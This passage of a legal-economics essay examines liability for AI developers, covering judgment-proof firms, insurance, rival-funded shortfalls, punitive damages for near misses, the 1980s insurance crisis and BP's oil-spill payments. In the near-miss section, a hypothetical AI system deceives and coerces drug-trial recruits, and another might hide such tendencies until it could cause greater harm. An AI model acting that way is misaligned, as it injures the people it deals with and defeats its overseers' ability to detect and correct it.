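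In *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, Geistfeld offers another defence of limits on duty by arguing that there isn't enough money to compensate everyone. He uses this to explain why courts often refuse claims for financial loss and emotional distress while protecting people from physical harm. But that argument gives bodily injuries high priority, so Julius Strauss's fall should have ranked ahead of the grocery chain's lost business.

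## Whether a duty matters when the defendant could not pay anyway

The safeguard example has mostly assumed that the developer could pay for all the harm it caused. But once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs it nothing more. If developers would ignore liability on that scale anyway, a judge who denied a duty might save a great deal in legal costs without making anyone less careful.

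A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a judgment for $100,000 the same as a judgment for $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on running it safely, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

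As before, the aim is to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care and p(x) is the probability of a harm of size h. Under strict liability, a company with assets y, smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care, though it takes more as its assets rise. Under negligence, a poor company behaves in the same way, but once its assets reach some level below h, it takes the full care the law requires, because doing so removes its liability completely, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely.

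### The safeguard example with limited assets

Suppose the developer owes everyone a duty and has assets of A. The calculation is the same as for surviving customer claims, because the developer's choice depends on how much it would have to pay, not on whether the law or its own assets set the limit. Under negligence, it buys the $30 million safeguard if 0.5% of A is more than $30 million, which requires assets above $6 billion. Under strict liability, 0.3% of A has to be more than $30 million, which requires assets above $10 billion.

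If the developer has less than $6 billion, it skips the safeguard whether or not it owes a duty, but the duty still helps the victims a little. If the developer had $4 billion, for example, 200,000 people who had each lost $100,000 could recover up to $20,000 each, before legal costs.

Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care costs money, strict liability may lead to more care than negligence. A company that might go bankrupt bears less than the full cost of its precautions, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims. This saving is tiny when disasters are rare. In the example it is $60,000 a year (0.2% of $30 million), which lowers the strict liability threshold from $10 billion to $9.98 billion.

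Larger disasters may also need more expensive precautions. In the table, the developer has $20 billion, and a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.2% always costs 0.15% of the possible harm. With these numbers, its net benefit to society equals its cost.

| Possible harm | Yearly cost of the safeguard | Bought under negligence? | Bought under strict liability? | Society's yearly loss if a court replaces negligence with no duty |
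|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $3 million | Yes | Yes | $3 million |
| $20 billion | $30 million | Yes | Yes | $30 million |
| $60 billion | $90 million | Yes | No | $90 million |
| $200 billion | $300 million | No | No | Nothing |

A no-duty rule therefore does the most damage in the middle range, where the harm is huge but the company could pay at least 30% of it (with these numbers). The estimated cost of the 1977 blackout was a small part of Con Edison's equity, which put the company well inside that range. So nobody could have defended the Strauss ruling on the ground that the company would have ignored the liability.

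The result in the last row depends on the safeguard being expensive. If $30 million a year were enough to guard against the $200 billion harm, the developer would buy the safeguard under either negligence or strict liability, and denying the duty would cost society $570 million a year. So even when a harm far exceeds what the company could pay, a duty is still useful unless adequate care costs more than the company stands to lose.

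### How well courts would have to judge care

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other, which is considerably more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would take everything it has. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been reasonable. He thinks even a modestly better chance of persuading the jury would be a significant incentive when so much is at stake. He adds that the company's lawyers could tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

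The incentive is real but small compared with the harm. If the developer has $900 billion, a 1% chance of losing it all has an expected cost of $9 billion. The safer release could save at most that much, and only if courts were certain to excuse it and to condemn the riskier one. If it lowered the chance of being found liable by ten percentage points, it would save $900 million. The riskier release adds $40 billion in expected harm (1% of $4 trillion). A developer that expected to earn an extra $10 billion from the riskier release would choose it even if the courts were perfect.

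Ramakrishnan's second example, in a footnote, is a developer with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion in harm. The risk is 2% without precautions, 1% with a basic safety regime costing $10 million, 0.5% with an advanced one costing $50 million, and 0.1% with a comprehensive one costing $200 million. He says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely courts track the reductions in risk.

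The comprehensive regime is best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million including the remaining harm, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced regime. But the developer wouldn't choose it, since even with no precautions it would expect to lose only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. If a court correctly demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would do best with the basic one, which would cost it $10 million plus $50 million in expected damages. If the court demanded only the advanced regime, the developer would adopt it, because complying would cost $50 million instead of $60 million, so the lower standard would lead to more care.

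Courts also make mistakes about individual defendants. The next table again uses the $30 million safeguard and the $20 billion harm, and varies the chance that a court finds the developer careless after a disaster.

| Found careless without the safeguard | Found careless with the safeguard | Assets above which the developer buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $6 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $7.5 billion |
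| 100% | 100% | $10 billion |
| 60% | 0% | $10 billion |
| 50% | 25% | $15 billion |

If courts wrongly hold careful developers liable, negligence at worst becomes strict liability, with its $10 billion threshold. Wrongly excusing careless developers can weaken deterrence further. If courts catch fewer than 60% of careless developers, strict liability gives a developer with limited assets more reason to buy the safeguard than negligence does, even if courts never hold a careful developer liable.

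It is hard to predict which mistake would be more common. After a trillion-dollar disaster, a jury may struggle to believe that the developer behaved reasonably. But the victims have to prove what the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Ramakrishnan would help them by letting a claim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, or by making the developer prove that it took care. Judging by the table, helping victims in this way would usually be worth some extra harshness towards careful developers, at least for its effect on care.

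### What the leading developers could pay

The largest developers are now far above the thresholds in the safeguard example. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first trading day, 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Smaller developers have much less, and the same paper found it entirely plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt many start-ups.

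However, market value mostly reflects the future profits investors expect, and it can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at a price that valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and within a few hours it lost about $260 billion of that value without any disaster.

Cash is more dependable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. The share sale and a private placement then raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). If all of that went to the company, it has had roughly $250 billion to draw on. It could pay for the $20 billion harm in cash, and probably also for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts at $125 billion. No developer could pay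 for a disaster as costly as Friedman's other comparison, the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Other creditors also have claims on the company's money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, refers to a "$441 billion asterisk". Injured people usually rank behind secured lenders in an American bankruptcy, and they share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose $100 billion is left, victims are owed $300 billion and suppliers are owed $100 billion for cancelled contracts. The suppliers' claims would reduce the victims' payout from $100 billion to $75 billion, but they wouldn't weaken deterrence much, since the company's owners lose everything either way.

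Deterrence depends on how much the owners would have left for the courts to take. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a young AI company's assets are mostly software, know-how and staff. Such assets are hard to sell, and California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Investors might put in more money after a disaster, or they might all try to sell at once.

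Suppose a disaster cost a developer worth $1.75 trillion 90% of its value through lost customers, departing staff and government restrictions. Liability could then take at most the remaining $175 billion. If adequate care always cost 0.15% of the possible harm, as in the earlier table, a negligence rule would still lead the developer to take adequate care for harms of up to about $580 billion.

But the developer would have lost almost $1.6 trillion even if it owed nobody a duty. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of that loss by 0.3 percentage points would be worth more than $4.7 billion a year to its shareholders. If managers protect shareholders' money, the duty adds relatively little incentive to prevent disasters that would wreck the business anyway. It adds most when a disaster badly hurts strangers but leaves the business largely intact. A worm that damages other people's machines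 might be such a case, if the developer's own customers kept using its models.

A judge who denied a duty because developers couldn't pay would also be relying on figures that soon go out of date. In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. A precedent set that month would still apply now that Anthropic is worth almost thirty times as much, and it would cover both rich and poor developers.

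### Minimum assets, insurance and other people's money

If companies have too little to lose, one answer is to require a minimum level of assets from anyone who carries on a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005) analyses this rule in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The best minimum in his model is lower than the possible harm. In the safeguard example, assets of $6 billion are enough under negligence, although the harm is $20 billion.

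However, a minimum also excludes companies that should be allowed to operate. In his 1986 paper, Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should be able to run the plant, but a $2 million minimum might prevent it. This matters less if companies can easily raise more capital. OpenAI could easily meet a $6 billion minimum, but most start-ups couldn't, including those whose models are worth more than the risk they create.

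Compulsory insurance lets a company without much money pay for the risk in instalments. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person takes more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead. A company can often borrow against its future profits to pay the premium, so the requirement is less likely to exclude a worthwhile business.

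Whether insurance makes a company more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer charges less when a company installs the safeguard, the company has a reason to install it. If the insurer can't check, insurance can make the company less careful. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Once insured, the utility might skip inspections or staff training that its insurer wouldn't notice, whereas without insurance its own $200 million would be at risk. A company that could still go bankrupt also has less to lose after paying the premium. All this assumes that someone would sell the policy, which is doubtful for the largest AI risks.

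When a company can't pay, a court or legislature could also hold its shareholders liable for the rest, although they normally lose only what they invested. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that shareholders have their own money at stake and can control what the company does. A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary meets both conditions. Making the parent liable would also stop it from moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Small shareholders meet the conditions much less well, because they have little control. Anthropic sold more than a billion shares in its public offering, and a person who owns fifty of them can't supervise how the company trains a model.

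Lenders are in a better position to ask questions before they lend. If they were liable for a borrower's disasters, they might insist on safeguards as a condition of the loan. But a lender that couldn't observe the borrower's precautions would charge more interest, which would leave the borrower with less to lose. Shavell cites research suggesting that lenders might also hold less capital to limit their own exposure. It can therefore be better to make lenders liable for only part of the shortfall. A milder option is to pay accident victims before secured lenders in a bankruptcy. Lenders would then risk only the money they had lent but still have a reason to care about safety.

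### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it is. He takes the idea from American insurance, where the surviving insurers in a state help to pay the claims of one that fails. A formula could estimate a developer's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

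Suppose a developer with $4 billion could cause the $20 billion harm, and five equally risky rivals would each have to pay $3.2 billion of the shortfall. Under negligence, the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard on its own, since spending $30 million would save it only $20 million a year in expected damages. But without the safeguard, each rival would face an expected cost of $16 million a year, or $80 million for all five. Each could pay the developer a little over $2 million a year to install the safeguard and still save far more than it paid.

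The proposal increases the developer's care only through this kind of pressure, because its own loss is still limited to $4 billion. The rivals therefore need to know whether it has installed the safeguard, but companies in a race guard their technical secrets. The rivals may also need permission to cooperate, and Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt. But a group of leading developers that could set safety conditions for everyone might use them to keep newcomers out. A careless developer could also demand more money from its rivals for safeguards that it should have bought anyway.

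Friedman takes seriously the objection that developers will be less careful if their rivals pay for part of the damage. His simplest answer is to have the rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. He is reluctant to insist on this, because a developer close to an important safety breakthrough might be worth saving, and its staff and technology could end up with someone less scrupulous. He therefore considers starting the payments earlier and making the developer repay them over time. In the example, if the rivals paid everything above $2 billion and were never repaid, buying the safeguard would save the developer only $10 million a year in expected damages, instead of $20 million.

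He also hopes that charging riskier developers a larger share will encourage care. But computing power and revenue mainly measure a developer's size. A developer that bought the safeguard would owe the same share as before unless the formula also accounted for its precautions. A catastrophe might also destroy confidence in the whole industry, so the rivals could lose much of their value just when they had to pay.

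The plan would also fail under a no-duty rule, because if the responsible developer owes the victims nothing, there is no shortfall for its rivals to share. Friedman says rivals will have little to fear if courts rarely hold developers liable.

### Punishing the near misses

Weil would make the developer pay before a catastrophe, while it still can. He proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one. In his example, a system recruiting patients for a drug trial struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but the system has shown that it will deceive and coerce people in ways that nobody intended. A more cautious system might have hidden this until it could do much more damage.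 The developer would pay for both the injuries and the larger risk it created.

The size of each punitive award depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for every $5 trillion catastrophe, punitive damages of $5 billion each would cover the expected harm, and a large developer could pay them. If there are only ten, each award would have to be $500 billion, and a single one might bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts this limit and thinks governments may need to approve models before release, much as they approve drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare.

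Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A tenfold error in the estimated number of near misses per catastrophe would cause a tenfold error in every award. Weil wants researchers to develop better methods for measuring these risks. American constitutional law also restricts punitive damages that are far larger than the compensation in the same case, as these awards often would be.

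A more worrying problem is that the proposal depends on people finding out about near misses. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, because their own records can help claimants win punitive damages. If one incident in a drug trial could cost $5 billion, a developer would have a strong reason to settle quietly with the patients and not investigate what else the system might have done. The law would probably have to require developers to report such incidents, with penalties for hiding them.

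A no-duty rule for mass harms wouldn't necessarily bar claims like these, since a near miss may injure too few people to overwhelm the courts with lawsuits. But the rule would give the developer a good argument against punitive damages. If the developer would have owed no duty to the millions of people a catastrophe might have hurt, a court arguably has no basis for punishing it for putting them at risk.

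## What the liability insurance crisis of the 1980s shows

In 1985, the year New York's highest court ruled against Julius Strauss, American towns, businesses and charities were struggling to buy liability insurance. Premiums for general liability cover, which pays when an organisation injures someone or damages their property, had barely grown in the early 1980s. *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997) reports that they then grew by more than 70% a year in 1985 and 1986, nearly tripling in two years. If courts can make a risk uninsurable by expanding liability, there should be evidence of it in this period.

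### Who lost their insurance

Insurers began cancelling policies and raising prices in mid-1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sky-high liability costs have wide impact*. Cover was especially hard to get for pollution, bars, day-care centres and doctors, and for any amount above $50 million. Time's *Sorry, Your Policy Is Canceled* reports that the city of Hartford, Connecticut, where many insurers have their headquarters, had its cover fall from $31 million to $4 million while its premiums rose by 20%.

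Bridgman's *Liability-Insurance Crisis Deepening* reported in February 1986 that day-care centres, schools and towns still couldn't find affordable cover. Abraham's *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* adds that in some states that year, nurse-midwives, day-care centres and bars couldn't buy cover at any price for months at a time. Cities removed playground equipment and schools removed diving boards, and Priest's *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* pointed out in 1987 that they had not put them back.

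The best figures come from a survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) compares what organisations paid for insurance in 1985 and 1986. In the table, excess cover means an extra policy that pays only after a claim has used up the first one.

| Cover bought by large organisations | Median rise in premium | Mean rise in premium |
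|---|---|---|
| General liability, first policy | 54% | 162% |
| General liability, excess | 214% | 343% |
| Commercial vehicles, first policy | 43% | 82% |
| Directors' and officers' liability, first policy | 43% | 273% |

The median increase for small businesses was smaller, at 14% for general liability. Most buyers of either size kept their cover, though often with a larger deductible or a lower limit. Large organisations spent 0.6% of their revenue or budget on liability insurance in 1986, up from 0.3%, an increase unlikely to close many of them. The exception was pollution cover, which 55% of the large organisations that needed it couldn't find, up from 32%.

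These averages don't contradict the stories about midwives and playgrounds. The results include only 57 small businesses, and GAO says its broad sample would have missed small groups in serious trouble.

Many policies also became narrower. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, even if the victim sues ten years later. A claims-made policy covers only claims filed while it is in force, so the customer bears the risk of later ones. Priest called the switch to claims-made policies universal, but GAO found no marked increase in them between 1985 and 1986. Insurers had reason to want the change, because many courts in asbestos cases had held liable every insurer that had ever covered the company, sometimes going back 20 or 30 years.

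### Why insurers might have pulled back

Priest thinks insurers withdrew because the new liabilities courts imposed on companies made it too hard to group similar risks together. Without that problem, companies liable for more injuries should want more insurance, and insurers should be glad to sell it.

Suppose four manufacturers expect claims of $40,000, $70,000, $110,000 and $180,000 a year, and their insurer can't tell which are riskier. Each will pay up to 30% more than its own expected claims to avoid the risk. To cover all four, the insurer has to charge the average, $100,000. The first two manufacturers would pay at most $52,000 and $91,000, so they leave. The average for the other two is $145,000, but the third manufacturer won't pay more than $143,000, so it leaves too. Only the riskiest manufacturer still buys insurance, at $180,000 a year.

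If the expected claims had been $85,000, $95,000, $105,000 and $115,000, the average would have been the same and everyone would have stayed. Doubling all four amounts wouldn't make anyone leave either. A pool unravels when its members differ too much, however large the total. Priest's theory therefore requires courts to have widened the differences between companies, or between the customers whose injuries each company had to cover. He argues that they widened the differences between customers. A driver's own insurer can charge a teenager more than a careful commuter, but a car maker has to include the same liability cost in the price of the car for both.

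The economists Ralph Winter and Anne Gron offered a rival theory based on insurers' capital. An insurer can safely sell only so much cover for each dollar of capital it holds. If claims on old policies turn out higher than it expected, its capital shrinks and it has to sell less cover, so prices rise above the expected cost of claims. Investors may be slow to replace the lost capital, because some of their money would make old policies safer without the holders paying extra, and because they may suspect that the insurer is hiding further losses. High prices gradually rebuild the capital, and the shortage ends.

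Another explanation Abraham considers is the fall in interest rates. Insurers invest premiums until claims arrive, so when rates were high around 1980 they could sell policies cheaply and still profit. He estimates that losing an extra return of 3% to 5% a year could have raised premiums by at most about 50%, and only for claims that take six to eight years to pay. General liability claims took about five years on average, so even losing an extra 5% a year would explain a rise of only 28%, far less than the rise in premiums for excess cover.

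Abraham puts more weight on uncertainty about the law. Insurers may have added a charge for liabilities they couldn't predict, such as diseases that appear decades after exposure to a chemical. He gives little weight to collusion, because the industry had competed fiercely on price until about 1983. He also cites Priest's argument that a cartel would be unlikely to refuse to sell to people willing to pay very high prices.

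| Explanation | Price compared with expected claims | Where the trouble should be worst | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unravelling pools | Normal, but for fewer and riskier customers | Where insurers can't separate good risks from bad | When liability shrinks |
| Shortage of capital | High until insurers rebuild their capital | Where a policy needs the most capital | Within a few years |
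| Falling interest rates | Normal once insurers count investment income | Where claims take longest to pay | After one moderate rise |
| Earlier underpricing | Low before the crisis, then normal | Where insurers can hide losses longest | When prices catch up |
| Legal uncertainty | High, to cover the unknown | Where courts are changing the rules | When the rules settle |
| Collusion | High | Where few insurers compete | When competitors enter |

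### What insurers' accounts show

Tort costs were rising. Abraham cites a 130% increase in losses under commercial liability policies between 1979 and 1984, while the economy grew by about 50% before adjusting for inflation. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* also concludes that insurers did not invent the problem, and that high interest rates had partly hidden it. But costs had been rising for years, so they don't explain why premiums jumped in 1985.

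The crisis arose partly because premiums had been too low. In *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, Harrington and Danzon (1994) measured how much insurers later had to raise their estimates of claims from accidents in 1980 to 1982. Insurers that passed a lot of their business on to reinsurers generally raised their estimates more and had also grown faster. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, raised theirs less and grew more slowly. Inexperience made no consistent difference, so newcomers' optimistic guesses don't seem to have been the cause. Harrington and Danzon think some insurers sold policies too cheaply because they had little to lose if they failed and state guaranty funds protected their customers. This is the judgment-proof problem again, with the insurer as the company that can't pay.

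They also found large forecasting errors across the whole industry, so recklessness wasn't the only problem. In *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance*, Harrington makes the same point about Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty, three big insurers that failed in the period. Congressional investigators accused them of deliberately underestimating claims, but he thinks much of the rise in claims was unpredictable.

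Cummins and Danzon tested the capital theory using 1980 to 1988 accounts from 45 insurers that sold about 85% of the country's general liability insurance. They defined the price as premiums net of selling expenses, divided by the present value of expected claims. Across the industry, this ratio fell from 1982 to 1984, recovered in 1985 and 1986, and then fell again. At its peak it was only slightly higher than in the calmer years at either end of the decade. Most of the jump in premiums therefore reflected higher expected claims, lower interest rates and a return to normal pricing.

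The capital theory did badly in other ways too. It predicts high prices when the industry is short of capital, but in the main version of the test, prices were higher when the industry had more capital. Cummins and Danzon report that Winter's own results supported his theory before 1980 but not during the crisis. Gron's results supported it for insurance such as fire cover, where claims arrive quickly, but not for general liability.

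These tests have weaknesses. The 45-firm study measures each insurer's average price across everything it sold, because the data didn't allow a separate test for general liability. The measured price also depends on insurers' own forecasts of claims. J. Robert Hunter, a consumer advocate who replied to Harrington, argued that insurers' reserves for claims were $1 billion to $2 billion too high from 1985 on. If so, the true price was higher than the measured one. Cummins and Danzon answer this kind of doubt by noting that actual payments had caught up with the forecasts by 1987 and 1988. They also concede that a shortage of capital may have had some effect.

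The 45-firm study doesn't rule out Priest's explanation either. If low-risk companies leave a pool, expected claims per customer and premiums rise together, so the ratio between them stays normal. A better test is whether companies left. In GAO's survey, 121 large organisations had general liability cover in 1985 and 119 had it in 1986. For product liability the numbers were 92 and 93, and few organisations switched to insuring themselves. But the number with pollution cover fell from 31 to 17. That looks like a collapsing pool, although insurers' inability to predict the law would have had the same effect.

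No theory based only on prices explains why insurers refused some customers altogether. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* calls these refusals the most prominent feature of such crises and says the capital theory leaves them unexplained. Cummins and Danzon suspect that legal uncertainty made some risks unusually hard to price, and an actuary told Time the same about day-care centres.

### How the crisis ended

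The crisis had suddenly dropped out of the headlines by January 1987, when Gattuso (1987) reviewed it in *The Liability Insurance Crisis*. Insurers had raised record amounts of new capital in 1985 and 1986. Dozens of large American companies had also founded their own insurers, ACE in 1985 and XL in 1986, to provide the excess liability cover they couldn't buy elsewhere. Both insurers later covered many other customers, and ACE took the name Chubb after buying that insurer in 2016.

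ACE and XL fit more than one theory. Their founders may have been low-risk companies leaving a pool with riskier ones, as Priest would expect, or large companies with capital to invest when capital was scarce. Cummins and Danzon suggest a third explanation, that customers owned so many of the new insurers because companies know their own risks better than outside investors do. Whichever explanation is right, very large liabilities were still insurable once someone provided the capital.

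Priest thought the calm was misleading. He argued that companies that insured themselves had only postponed the cost, and that products that had been withdrawn stayed off the market. He cited a survey in which a quarter of the country's 500 largest corporations had withdrawn products or services because of liability. These losses may well have lasted, and some of the products may have been worth more than the harm they caused, though others presumably weren't. Priest accepted that some kinds of insurance had become easier to buy, but he attributed this to long-term, perhaps permanent, cuts in the activities that needed insuring. The new capital insurers had raised would also have eased the shortage.

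Doctors faced sharp premium increases in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and again in the early 2000s, and Cato Institute (2002) describes a recurring pattern in which cheap cover lasts until a large, unexpected loss sets off another crisis. Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, had already observed that these cycles seemed to be getting larger and had been increasingly concentrated in liability insurance since the 1960s. This trend gives some support to the view that tort law makes the cycle worse. But repeated crises are hard to reconcile with a permanent collapse, because cover must have become plentiful again between them.

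### Which explanation would justify a no-duty rule

A temporary shortage of insurers' capital is a poor reason to deny a duty of care, because the shortage may end in two years and the precedent could last for decades. If underpriced policies or falling interest rates caused the shortage, the remedy has even less to do with who can sue a careless company.

Legal uncertainty is a better reason to limit liability, because insurers can price a clear rule more easily than a vague one, but a court can also impose a clear duty. A ruling that a utility must pay everyone it physically injures through gross negligence is no vaguer than Kaye's ruling, which left open whether a customer's spouse could recover.

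Priest's remedy for the crisis was for courts to concentrate on reducing accidents and stop using tort law to compensate people for accidents that nobody could have prevented. A company that failed to take reasonable care would presumably still be liable. A lasting collapse of insurance caused by expanding liability would be the best argument for no-duty rules, but on Priest's view the crisis is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, and the man on the dark stairs should have had his claim.

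Priest's argument about consumers also depends on the victim being a customer. Careful drivers may reasonably stop buying a car if they have to pay more for it because careless drivers crash the same model. Remote victims don't buy the product, so they can't drop out. Customers who give up a product because its price now includes the harm it does to strangers are responding as Shavell's taxi passengers do when the fare includes injuries to pedestrians, and this doesn't mean that insurance has failed.

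### What the tort reforms achieved

Most state legislatures acted before it was clear which explanation was right. The Mackinac Center, a think tank that favours limits on lawsuits, says more than 40 states reformed their tort or insurance law. Some legislatures demanded premium cuts in return, reasoning that the reforms would also reduce claims under policies that insurers had already sold at high prices.

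The best evidence on the reforms' effects comes from medical malpractice. *The Effects Of Tort Reform On Medical Malpractice Insurers' Ultimate Losses* reviews studies that compare states with different reforms. Caps on damages for things like pain and suffering were the most influential reform, reducing both insurers' losses and their loss ratios (losses divided by premiums).

A lower loss ratio means premiums fell by a smaller percentage than losses did. If an insurer collects $100 million and its losses drop from $80 million to $60 million, it would have to cut premiums to $75 million to keep the ratio at 80%. When the ratio falls, the insurer has kept some of the saving, though competition might later force it to pass on more. These studies also rely on insurers' reported losses, which include forecasts, so they partly measure what insurers believed the reforms would do.

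The evidence on availability is weaker. Cover became easier to find soon after the reforms, but insurers had also just raised prices and capital. So many states acted at once that few were left for comparison. States also set up programmes to match customers with willing insurers. In Illinois, 43% of applicants eventually received an offer, but 38% of those offers took between three and eleven months. Officials thought such programmes had helped, but GAO found the programmes' data too limited to determine whether they had.

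Even if damages caps clearly succeeded, we could conclude little about no-duty rules. A cap leaves the company liable for most of an ordinary victim's medical bills and lost wages, so it preserves much more of the incentive to take care than a no-duty rule would. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* identifies the legal climate as the main long-term cause of the crisis, but concludes that "quick-fix" reforms couldn't cure it.

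### From many claims to one disaster

The crisis came from claims that slowly accumulated under policies insurers had sold over many years. A citywide blackout or an escaped computer worm would instead cause most of its losses at once, on a known date. Policy limits would also protect an insurer better, because it would face one limit for one event rather than having a court later add up the limits on 20 years of old policies.

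The insurers' accounts give a rough idea of how large a single loss they could have absorbed. Together, the 45 insurers that Cummins and Danzon studied held an average of about $47 billion of capital and added about $2.4 billion a year to their estimates of old claims. The $20 billion harm in the safeguard example is worth about $6.5 billion in 1985 prices. Covering all of it would have taken about a seventh of the insurers' capital in a day, more than they added to those estimates in two and a half years. They could have paid, though premiums would probably have jumped afterwards. The $200 billion harm would have exceeded their total capital.

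Correlated losses are expensive to insure because they tie up so much capital, and the crisis lends that concern some support. The median price of excess cover rose four times as much as the price of a first policy, and the share of large organisations satisfied with their excess product cover fell from 86% to 60%. When insurers become nervous, the top layers of cover, which matter most in a catastrophe, seem to deteriorate first. But the experience of ACE and XL suggests that the companies at risk can sometimes provide those layers themselves.

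Pollution is the mass harm in the record that came closest to being uninsurable. By October 1987, GAO had found only one company actively selling pollution insurance to organisations that handled toxic substances. Defenders of limits on liability can fairly cite this. But federal law was also making companies pay to clean up old waste sites, even if they had been careful. An insurer that refuses to cover that obligation might still cover a company for its future carelessness, and nobody in the 1980s tested whether a narrower duty would have brought insurers back.

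## What happened to firms that faced very large liability, and to their care

Defenders of no-duty rules predict that mass liability will destroy useful firms, while critics predict that firms will take less care if courts excuse them from the duty to take it. There is some evidence on both predictions, because a few large companies have faced enormous claims and several legal changes have raised or lowered the liability that other firms could face.

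### BP and the claims that the ordinary rule bars

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out off Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and more than 200 million gallons of oil escaped, according to Claims Journal (2013). Hotels, restaurants and charter boats along the Gulf coast lost customers, often without any oil touching their property. The *Robins* decision would normally have barred their claims as pure economic loss. Carl Barbier, the federal judge in charge of the litigation, wrote in a ruling that most such claimants, apart from commercial fishermen, "would not have had a viable cause of action" before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (Courthouse News).

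The Act allows claims for lost profits without property damage, so BP faced claims that judges usually reject. The table shows its main payments.

| Payment | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| First claims fund | Over $6 billion | People and businesses behind about 221,300 claims |
| Court-supervised settlement | Over $12 billion | More than 130,000 people and businesses |
| Separate deals with claimants who left that settlement | About $5.1 billion | Some 20,000 people and businesses |
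| Settlement with governments | $20.8 billion | The federal government and five states |

The first figure comes from Claims Journal, the next two from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order Regarding the Court Supervised Settlement Program* (2021), and the last from the US Department of the Interior's *Historic NRDAR Settlement Reached for Deepwater Horizon Spill*. BP estimated its total costs at $61.6 billion, according to Bousso's *BP puts 2010 Gulf of Mexico penalties at $62 billion*.

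That was nearly four times BP's 2009 profit of about $17 billion, and about 60% of its equity. BP survived by selling oilfields and other assets for tens of billions of dollars, and these generally kept producing for their new owners. It also had time to pay, as Maine Public's *BP To Pay $18.7 Billion To Settle Gulf Coast Oil Spill Claims* (2015) describes instalments lasting 15 to 18 years. BP paid $1.2 billion of its settlement debt in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, while BP (2026) reported an underlying profit of $1.5 billion for the last quarter of that year alone. Tax relief also helped. Bousso reports that a final charge of $5.2 billion cost the company only about $2.5 billion after tax.

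A no-duty rule for economic loss would have saved BP less than the roughly $23 billion in the first three rows, because some of that money went to fishermen and property owners who could have sued anyway. BP would still have owed at least $38 billion, mostly for cleanup, penalties and damage to natural resources.

BP was one of the largest companies in the world, though. A driller with $5 billion would have gone bankrupt whether or not the hotels could sue.

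### Paying for losses that the spill may not have caused

BP had expected its settlement with private claimants to cost $7.8 billion, but the agreement had no overall cap, and the second and third rows of the table total about $17 billion. Much of the dispute was about causation. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Deepwater Horizon* (2014) explains that most businesses in the zone closest to the spill didn't have to provide evidence that it had caused their losses. Businesses further away had to show only that their revenue had followed one of several patterns. All claimants had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the spill was the cause.

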